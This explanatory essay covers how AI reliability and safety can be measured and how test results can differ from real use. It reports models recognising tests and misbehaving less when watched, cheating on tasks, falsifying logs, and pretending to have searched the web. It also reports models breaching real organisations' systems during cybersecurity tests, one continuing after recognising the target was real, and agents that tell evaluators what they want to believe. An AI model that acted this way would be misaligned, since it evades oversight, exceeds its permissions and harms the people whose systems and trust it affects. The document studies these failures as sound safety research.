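Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated operating conditions. Applying that definition requires knowing what counts as a failure, how often each kind of demand will occur and which operating conditions are covered. Rabanser and colleagues consider all three ill-defined for today's agents. They describe their metrics as a "working operationalization", a way to measure reliability until those definitions exist.

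On that account, the metrics sample reliability but don't specify it. They define exactly how to compute a score from a set of runs, but not which runs to include. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could set minimum scores before it lets an agent work with real customers. Suppose an airline requires a prompt robustness of at least 0.95. A supplier that applies the formula correctly to tidy paraphrases may pass, while the same agent would fail if the formula were applied just as correctly to messages full of typing errors and half-remembered booking numbers.

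Some of the conditions could be specified as exactly as a pixel ball. For example, a database reply with five fields can list them in 120 orders, so a tester can try every order and report the worst result. No such list exists for all the ways to ask for a refund, and deciding whether two requests mean the same thing takes human judgement, as it did in the bird-or-bicycle contest. In the Princeton tests, the changes that are hard to specify did the most harm, and those that are easy to specify did little.

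Repetition gives weak evidence about any single task. If an agent succeeds in five out of five runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that task is still 45%. Averages over many tasks are much more precise, but they describe performance on the benchmark's mix of tasks. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* notes that the quality of an estimate is limited by the quality of its reference answers and the inputs behind it.

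An airline could get closer to a specification by using its own records. It could define a failure as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and draw 300 requests at random from the previous quarter. If the agent handled all of them correctly in a copy of the booking system, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1% for similar requests. Running 300 different requests once is better for estimating that rate than running 60 requests five times, because repeated runs of one request tend to fail together. The airline would still need repeated runs to check whether two customers with the same request get the same answer.

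The result would apply only while the requests, the model and the harness stay the same, and only if the agent doesn't recognise the test and behave differently in it. Customers may change their requests once they learn what the agent will grant. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals. If the airline changed the model or the harness, it would need to test the agent on another 300 requests.

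## Inferring deployment failures from pre-deployment tests of language models

The developer of a new language model has to decide on a release before the public has used the model, so it can't draw test requests from its own records as an airline can. Test results can mislead because real use involves far more queries than any test, the model may behave differently when it detects a test, and the test environment may not be what the developer thinks it is.

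### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in 100,000. The chance that a test of 1,000 queries contains such a failure is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{1000}\approx 1\%$$

so the developer will almost certainly see a clean result. Ten million queries in use would then produce about 100 dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the clean test only puts the failure rate below 0.3%, which would allow 30,000.

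*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each test query's elicitation probability, which is the fraction of answers that would show the unwanted behaviour if the model answered the query many times. An ordinary test would usually miss the difference between a query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 and one that it always refuses. Their elicitation probabilities differ, and such differences help to predict the elicitation probabilities in a larger set of queries.

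The method assumes that the queries in the test and in use come from the same distribution. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches, which serves as a forecast for the worst of $n$ queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

with two positive constants, $C$ and $k$. Jones and colleagues fit the constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and then extend the curve.

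Suppose one test query in 100 reaches a probability of $10^{-5}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries multiplies the exponent by 0.8, and the formula multiplies it by 0.8 again for each further factor of ten, giving −3.2 at 10,000 queries and −2.56 at 100,000. The worst of the 1,000 test queries would succeed about once in 10,000 tries, while the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is about once in 360.

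Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, while the bell-curve method did so in 72%.

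Forecasts were much more accurate on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where they were off by an average of 0.05 in predicting the highest probability. But these questions were synthetic, and a model may act differently when it isn't choosing between two listed actions.

A large deployment can fail even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

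A forecast fitted to only ten points can depend heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. The experiments also stop at half a million queries and don't test shifts in the kind of query. Jones and colleagues expect attackers to adapt their queries to the model and users to find new uses for it. A curve fitted to earlier queries may then not describe the tail of the new distribution.

### A bound on the gap between test and use

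Total variation distance, which Kumar and colleagues used in their certificates for colour shifts, can also compare a test with real use. With $P$ for the distribution of inputs in the test and $Q$ for the one in use, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

where $A$ can be any set of inputs. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. One possible choice of $A$ is the set of inputs on which the model fails. The failure rates $F_P$ and $F_Q$ therefore satisfy

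$$|F_P-F_Q|\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

This bound holds for any fixed model and any definition of failure, even if the model's answers are partly random. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the outputs of two language models. That matters to a developer who tests one provider's copy of an open model and then uses another's.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates the distance between two sets of tasks by sorting the tasks into fixed categories and taking half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. Suppose coding, writing and medical questions make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a test, but 20%, 50% and 30% of real requests. The estimate is $(0.3+0.2+0.1)/2 = 0.3$. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can be too low but not too high, because it ignores differences within a category. For example,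 the medical questions in the test may all come from exams, while those in real requests come from frightened patients.

A model that can tell tests from real use shows that the distance is large. Suppose it labels 90% of test inputs as tests, and wrongly labels 30% of real inputs as tests. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of input, is $(90\%+70\%)/2 = 80\%$. The inputs it labels as tests form a set with probability 0.9 under $P$ and 0.3 under $Q$, so the distance is at least 0.6. In general,

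$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\ge 2\times\text{balanced accuracy}-1$$

With a balanced accuracy of 80%, the bound allows the failure rate in use to be up to 60 percentage points higher than in the test.

The actual gap may be far smaller. Suppose the model fails on 1% of the inputs it takes for tests and on 5% of the others, and nothing else about the inputs matters. It then fails on 1.4% of test inputs and 3.8% of real ones. This 2.4-point gap is the 60-point difference in how often the model takes test and real inputs for tests, multiplied by the 4-point difference in failure rate. A developer therefore needs to measure both how often a model recognises tests and how much recognition changes its behaviour.

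### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published measurements of it in September 2025. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, summarises them. During a stage of training that was meant to raise the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 model and included no alignment training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. In the finished model, such awareness changed how often it misbehaved.

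A model's written reasoning is an imperfect measure of why it behaves as it does. One test puts a model under pressure to falsify a log. Between a late stage of o3's training and its release, the share of its answers on this test that reasoned about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or learned to leave the grader out of its written reasoning.

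*Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for that model, the report a developer publishes with a new model. When researchers suppressed internal signals associated with the model's awareness of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look slightly too safe. But the model may also spot misuse partly because it suspects a test, in which case that suspicion would help in real use too.

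Later system cards from 2026 show that models' awareness of being tested is increasing, but they do not settle how it affects behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It reported that this awareness had only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour, and noted that Claude Mythos 5's awareness was not always visible in the model's text.

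In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signals connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card doesn't show how much those choices changed or in which direction. Without this information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of test awareness.

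*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. It adds one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment belongs to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. A test that included the line would therefore have understated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of almost five. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

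Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respect warnings while coding. All six did worse in the test than in comparable real sessions, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

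Success rates varied widely with what the models identified as the purpose of the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly identified it as a test about warnings, but in only 22.8% when they identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they treated the warning itself as a trick. The study matched tests to real sessions only approximately, so some of the gap between tests and real sessions may come from differences in the tasks. Even so, a developer can't assume that models will behave worse in real use than in tests and simply add a safety margin.

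### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took de-identified conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the release.

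The table shows how often three signs of evaluation awareness appeared with GPT-5.2. For the first sign, a separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as coming from a test or not.

| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
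| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The total variation distance between the scheming tests and real conversations is therefore at least 0.94. Much of that distance may be harmless, because the copy relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. For the replayed conversations, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.003. This is encouraging, but a better detector might still tell replayed and real conversations apart.

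When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which it had collected because earlier models failed on them, were right in 7. Compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, replay was more accurate for 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, partly because many rates had barely changed.

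Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

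A faithful copy is harder to build for agents, because a tool's output depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it picked the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code, past tool outputs and read-only network services.

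Outside researchers don't have such records. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. OpenAI points out that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that use has changed since then.

Replay can't forecast misbehaviour in response to requests that users start making only after a model becomes more capable. It also misses very rare failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. Developers can add tests based on failures they have already seen, and OpenAI reports that improving a model on such tests made it safer in use, but someone has to notice a failure before a test can be based on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges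 that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### A test environment with an open connection

Every calculation so far assumes that the developer knows what the test environment is. In July 2026, Anthropic found that it had been wrong about this in some of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find hidden information on a fictional company's network. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment.

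Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had left an isolated test environment. In six runs, models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, so a review of 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had a 4% chance of finding at least one. The figure is not a failure rate for released models, because four of the six runs used the same exercise and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers.

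In these incidents, the models correctly believed that they were in a test, but the systems they reached were real, which reverses the usual worry about evaluation awareness. The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, while an unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

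Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first evidence of the incidents. It is extending its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improving its tools for investigating them and checking suppliers more rigorously. It also wants to hold test environments to the same security standard as its other systems. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also reports organisational changes and a temporary halt in training. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents.

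Clearer instructions might also have helped. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were part of the exercise. In its published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, Anthropic already asks the model to behave as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test. A model that reliably did so would behave more similarly in tests and in deployment, and would do less damage when a supposed simulation turned out to be real.

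The condition "no internet access" was precise, and engineers could have checked it before each run by trying to connect from the test machines. Instead, both companies wrongly assumed that they had a shared understanding.

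## Guaranteed Safe AI and specifications over a model of the world

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests went wrong because of a false assumption about the world around the model. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing such assumptions into a mathematical model and then proving that an AI system is safe relative to it. The proof would bound the probability that the system's actions cause harm, such as a car hitting someone, whereas a pixel ball concerns the label a classifier returns for a slightly changed image.

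### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The approach has three components. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A car that has to keep to its lane shows how they fit together. Suppose the steering removes 10% of the car's distance from the lane centre every second, and the wind pushes it by at most 10 centimetres in that time. Those two statements are the world model. The specification is that the car stays within 1 metre of the centre. If it is within 1 metre now, then a second later it is within

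$$0.9\times 1 + 0.1 = 1 \text{ metre}$$

and the same step applies to every later second. This short proof covers every possible sequence of gusts, however long the car drives, which no number of test drives could do.

In general, let $\mathcal{M}$ be a set of world models that the designers consider possible, and $\varphi$ the specification. The guarantee has the form

$$\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\;\Pr_m\big[\text{the system violates }\varphi\big]\le\varepsilon$$

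As in a robust decision process, the set covers uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior this way. The model would list the actions a pedestrian might take without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier would have to check them all.

Each component can be weak or strong, and the paper grades them by how much safety they would provide.

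| Component | Lowest level | Intermediate levels | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | The specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | None | 1: human judges; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
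| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 4: automated search for failures; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above, while an ordinary benchmark is at level 2. A high level for one component doesn't compensate for a low level in another. For example, a perfect proof about a black-box simulator shows only that the system is safe in the simulator.

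One of the paper's examples is a driverless car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, so that avoiding a collision could take precedence over staying in the lane. The world model describes a set of scenarios, including the other parts of the car, other road users, the weather and the people involved. While the car drives, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, which has fewer rules to satisfy and makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The operational design domain would thus supply premises for a proof, and the car would check those premises itself.

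### What has been built

The best evidence that such proofs can protect systems from real attacks comes from conventional software. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, with a formal proof of correctness. It held up under sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann takes this to show that the approach works in principle, but adds that the effort of writing proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size.

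The programme, also called Safeguarded AI, belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and is due to end in 2027. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries behind a "gatekeeper", which lets an output through only if it comes with a guarantee. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should reach users only through such gatekeepers.

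ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In late 2025 it cancelled a call for teams to develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. The programme's leadership said in an interview published by ARIA (2025) that it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated team. The £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools instead. ARIA later dropped a second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, such as power grids, in which software controls physical processes. AI had advanced faster than ARIA had projected, and Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, now considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

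The programme now concentrates on an open-source toolkit that many AI agents can use to write models and proofs, and on cybersecurity as its first application. Its total budget is £59 million, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. By December 2026 the page listed eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A team from the earlier plan has interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of their work. These projects are under way, and ARIA doesn't report a finished AI system with all three components.

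Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because people designed the computers that the world model has to describe. Starting there also postpones the harder question of whether anyone can model a hospital or a city street well enough.

### When the model leaves something out

If a gust can push the car in the lane example by 15 centimetres a second, its distance from the centre can approach 1.5 metres. The proof is valid, but its premise is false. Real systems have failed this way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their hardware.

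The chance that the model is inadequate therefore limits what a certificate is worth. Suppose a certificate bounds the probability of harm at one in a million if the model is adequate, and there is a 1% chance that it isn't. Without further information about what happens in that case,

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le 0.000001 + 0.01 \approx 1\%$$

Almost all of the bound comes from doubt about the model. Halving that doubt would halve the bound, but a better proof that reduced one in a million to one in a billion would leave it at about 1%. The actual risk may be much lower, since an inadequate model doesn't always lead to harm, but the certificate gives no evidence of that.

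Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for errors that can occur at any step. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a system with a proof of safety over $n$ steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour. With an error rate of one in a million, the formula guarantees about 96.5% for that hour, but with one in 10,000 it guarantees less than 3%.

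Even with a proof, establishing the error rate requires data from the real world. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million correct predictions under the conditions of use. The proof may keep the data useful for longer, because observations of wind and wet roads, unlike test miles, remain valid after a software update. Observations of people become outdated sooner. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them.

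*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. Second, an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

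The last reply is the most convincing, since engineers are more likely to check an assumption once they have written it down. But a written list includes only the assumptions someone thought of, and an uncertainty set has the same limit. The argument about dangerous plans is weaker, because a planner needs to predict only the course it takes and can correct itself along the way, while a certificate has to cover everything that could go wrong.

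Monitoring can catch some errors in time. If the car measures that a gust has pushed it 12 centimetres, it can slow down before it drifts out of its lane. This works for quantities that the model predicts and the car measures, provided the backup (here, slowing down) is itself safe.

### Defining harm and finding the proofs

A specification over the world can be easier to write than one over inputs. Nobody can write a formula for all the images that show a pedestrian, but "the car does not touch a pedestrian" is a simple statement about positions in a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend specifying the whole system even when its parts, such as the network that recognises objects, have no formal definition of correctness. Verification is still difficult because it requires a model of how the pedestrian's position affects the camera image and the network's output.

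For more general systems, the specification itself is hard to write. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone may depend on many facts about that person, and people disagree about borderline cases. A substitute that is easier to measure can fail once a system optimises for it. For example, a car that must keep 2 metres from every person could satisfy the rule by stopping in a junction, where it blocks a fire engine. Learning the specification from people's choices doesn't solve the problem, because most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, however much data there is.

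Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what a system should do. They expect AI to help, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict, so people can decide between them. They also point to narrow requirements that would already be useful, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

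The remaining objection is that proofs may not scale. Even for single photographs, the verification of learned fog and blur in an earlier section worked only for tiny networks and small ranges. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that an AI can search for a proof by any method, however opaque, because a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm the result. They suggest training such an AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about the outside world.

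Ammann hopes to use learned certificates where an ordinary proof isn't feasible. In the lane example, the distance from the centre served as a certificate because one inequality about it was enough to prove that the specification would always hold. Nobody could write down such a quantity by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid, but another network might learn one that a small program can check. Nobody knows whether this will work at the scale of today's largest models. If it does, people will still have to review the specifications and assumptions, and Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on those.

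### Shifts as interventions on a causal model

A world model is more useful if it remains correct after something changes, and causal models are designed for this. A causal model consists of a graph showing which variables directly influence which others, and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. An intervention changes how one variable gets its value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, salting a road changes how often ice forms but not the air temperature.

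Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, treat distribution shifts as interventions and measure performance by regret, the expected payoff an agent loses compared with the best policy for the same environment. They prove that if an agent has low regret under a wide enough range of shifts, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment from its policies. The model is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret the error in its probabilities grows at most in proportion to the regret. The converse also holds, since anyone with a good causal model can work out a low-regret policy for each shift.

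The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value or transform it without regard to the others. They can affect any relevant variable, including those the agent can't observe.
- The agent's decision does not influence the variables that determine its payoff.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
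- The environment is not one of a negligible set of finely tuned exceptions.

The agent may also know which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the conclusion also holds for agents that lack this information.

### Reading a causal model off a commuter's choices

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a commuter decides each evening whether to drive or take the train the next morning. Driving is worth 1 on a clear road and 0 on an icy one, and the train is worth 0.5 either way. A perfect commuter therefore drives whenever the chance of ice is below 50%. An observer knows these payoffs and the commuter's decisions but nothing about the weather.

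The observer considers a shift in which frost is certain with probability $q$, and somebody clears the road with probability $1-q$. The commuter knows $q$ but not which of the two will happen. At low values of $q$ she drives, and at $q = 2/3$ she switches to the train. At that point the chance of ice must be exactly 50%, and ice can form only in the case with frost, so

$$q\cdot\Pr(\text{ice}\mid\text{do(frost)}) = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr(\text{ice}\mid\text{do(frost)}) = \frac{0.5}{2/3} = 75\%$$

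The word "do" marks an intervention, meaning that the experimenter imposes frost rather than just observing it. A similar experiment that prevents frost might give a 10% chance of ice. The difference shows that frost causes ice, directly or through other variables, which a correlation alone could not show. If a third experiment gives a 23% chance of ice on ordinary nights, frost must occur on 20% of them, because $0.2\times 75\% + 0.8\times 10\% = 23\%$. The observer now has the whole causal model of frost and ice.

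If the commuter is slightly careless and accepts a regret of up to 0.05, she may switch anywhere between $q = 0.6$ and $q = 0.73$. The observer can then only tell that the 75% figure lies between 68% and 83%, and might miss a weak causal link.

In the theorem, "learning a causal model" means that the agent's policies contain the same information as the model. The agent need not store the model in a form anyone could find inside a neural network. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an agent. If the training data fit two causal structures equally well, as the photographs of cows and camels fitted two labelling rules, no method can learn the right one without further assumptions.

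The theorem's condition on shifts is far stronger than what any benchmark tests. An agent that withstands 42 listed changes to a tabletop may have learned only fragments of the causal model. The theorem also leaves out most robot tasks, because a robot's movements change the state that determines its reward. It covers only shifts that can be treated as interventions, which excludes new variables and changes in how people select the data.

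Richens and Everitt suggest that one could extract an understandable causal model from a sufficiently robust controller. That would help with the world model that Dalrymple and colleagues need, but it risks circularity. The extracted model is trustworthy only if the controller is robust across all these distribution shifts, and the world model was meant to establish the safety of such a system.

### Capable agents and honest answers

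A specification could also use an AI's knowledge by eliciting its beliefs, for instance by requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this option but point out that it needs a reliable way to extract a system's beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training can produce an AI that honestly reports what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe.

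They define an agent as a map $\Gamma$ that returns a policy $\Gamma(\sigma)$ for every shift $\sigma$ of a causal model. The agent is robustly capable if each of these policies is optimal. As a robustness specification, this covers every intervention, counts any avoidable loss of expected payoff as a failure and allows no failures. No finite set of tests could confirm that a real system meets it. The definition also depends on a payoff function, so two agents with different payoffs can both be robustly capable and know the same facts, yet give different answers.

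An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most likely to be correct. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Developers might therefore hope to get honesty by rewarding true answers.

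Developers can reward only what an evaluator believes to be true. Suppose an AI has to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. If the engineer regularly overlooks a certain kind of fault during training, and the AI can predict this, the AI earns the most reward by calling code with that fault correct. Every robustly capable agent gives that answer even though it knows the code is faulty. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator because it reports what the evaluator would believe.

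Their main theorem shows that the risk remains even when grading is flawless. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes in training, but 10% of the programs after deployment contain faults too subtle for her to detect. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator both score 100% in training. If the AI can detect every fault, the honest agent is still right every time after deployment. The simulator is wrong on 10% of programs, and the engineer agrees with all its answers. If the training method does not favor one agent over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce either one.

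A specification of honest answers under shift therefore has to require more than good performance in every training environment, even with perfect labels. It has to refer to the agent's beliefs or to the truth in cases the evaluator gets wrong, and the evidence that an agent meets it has to come from something other than approved answers. A good causal model doesn't help here, since the simulator can have one too.

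Friedl and colleagues show that a dishonest agent is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods may favour either honest or dishonest agents, and feedback based on a network's internal workings could also distinguish between them. The analysis assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, which may be false for a system with unfamiliar concepts. The parts that rely on the causal-model theorem also depend on its conditions, although the researchers cite a partial extension to decisions that influence the environment.

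A developer could test for the difference by planting faults that the engineer is known to miss. An agent that reports them isn't simply imitating the engineer. But it might be predicting what the developer knows. If so, it would pass this test and still not report a fault that neither the developer nor the engineer had noticed.
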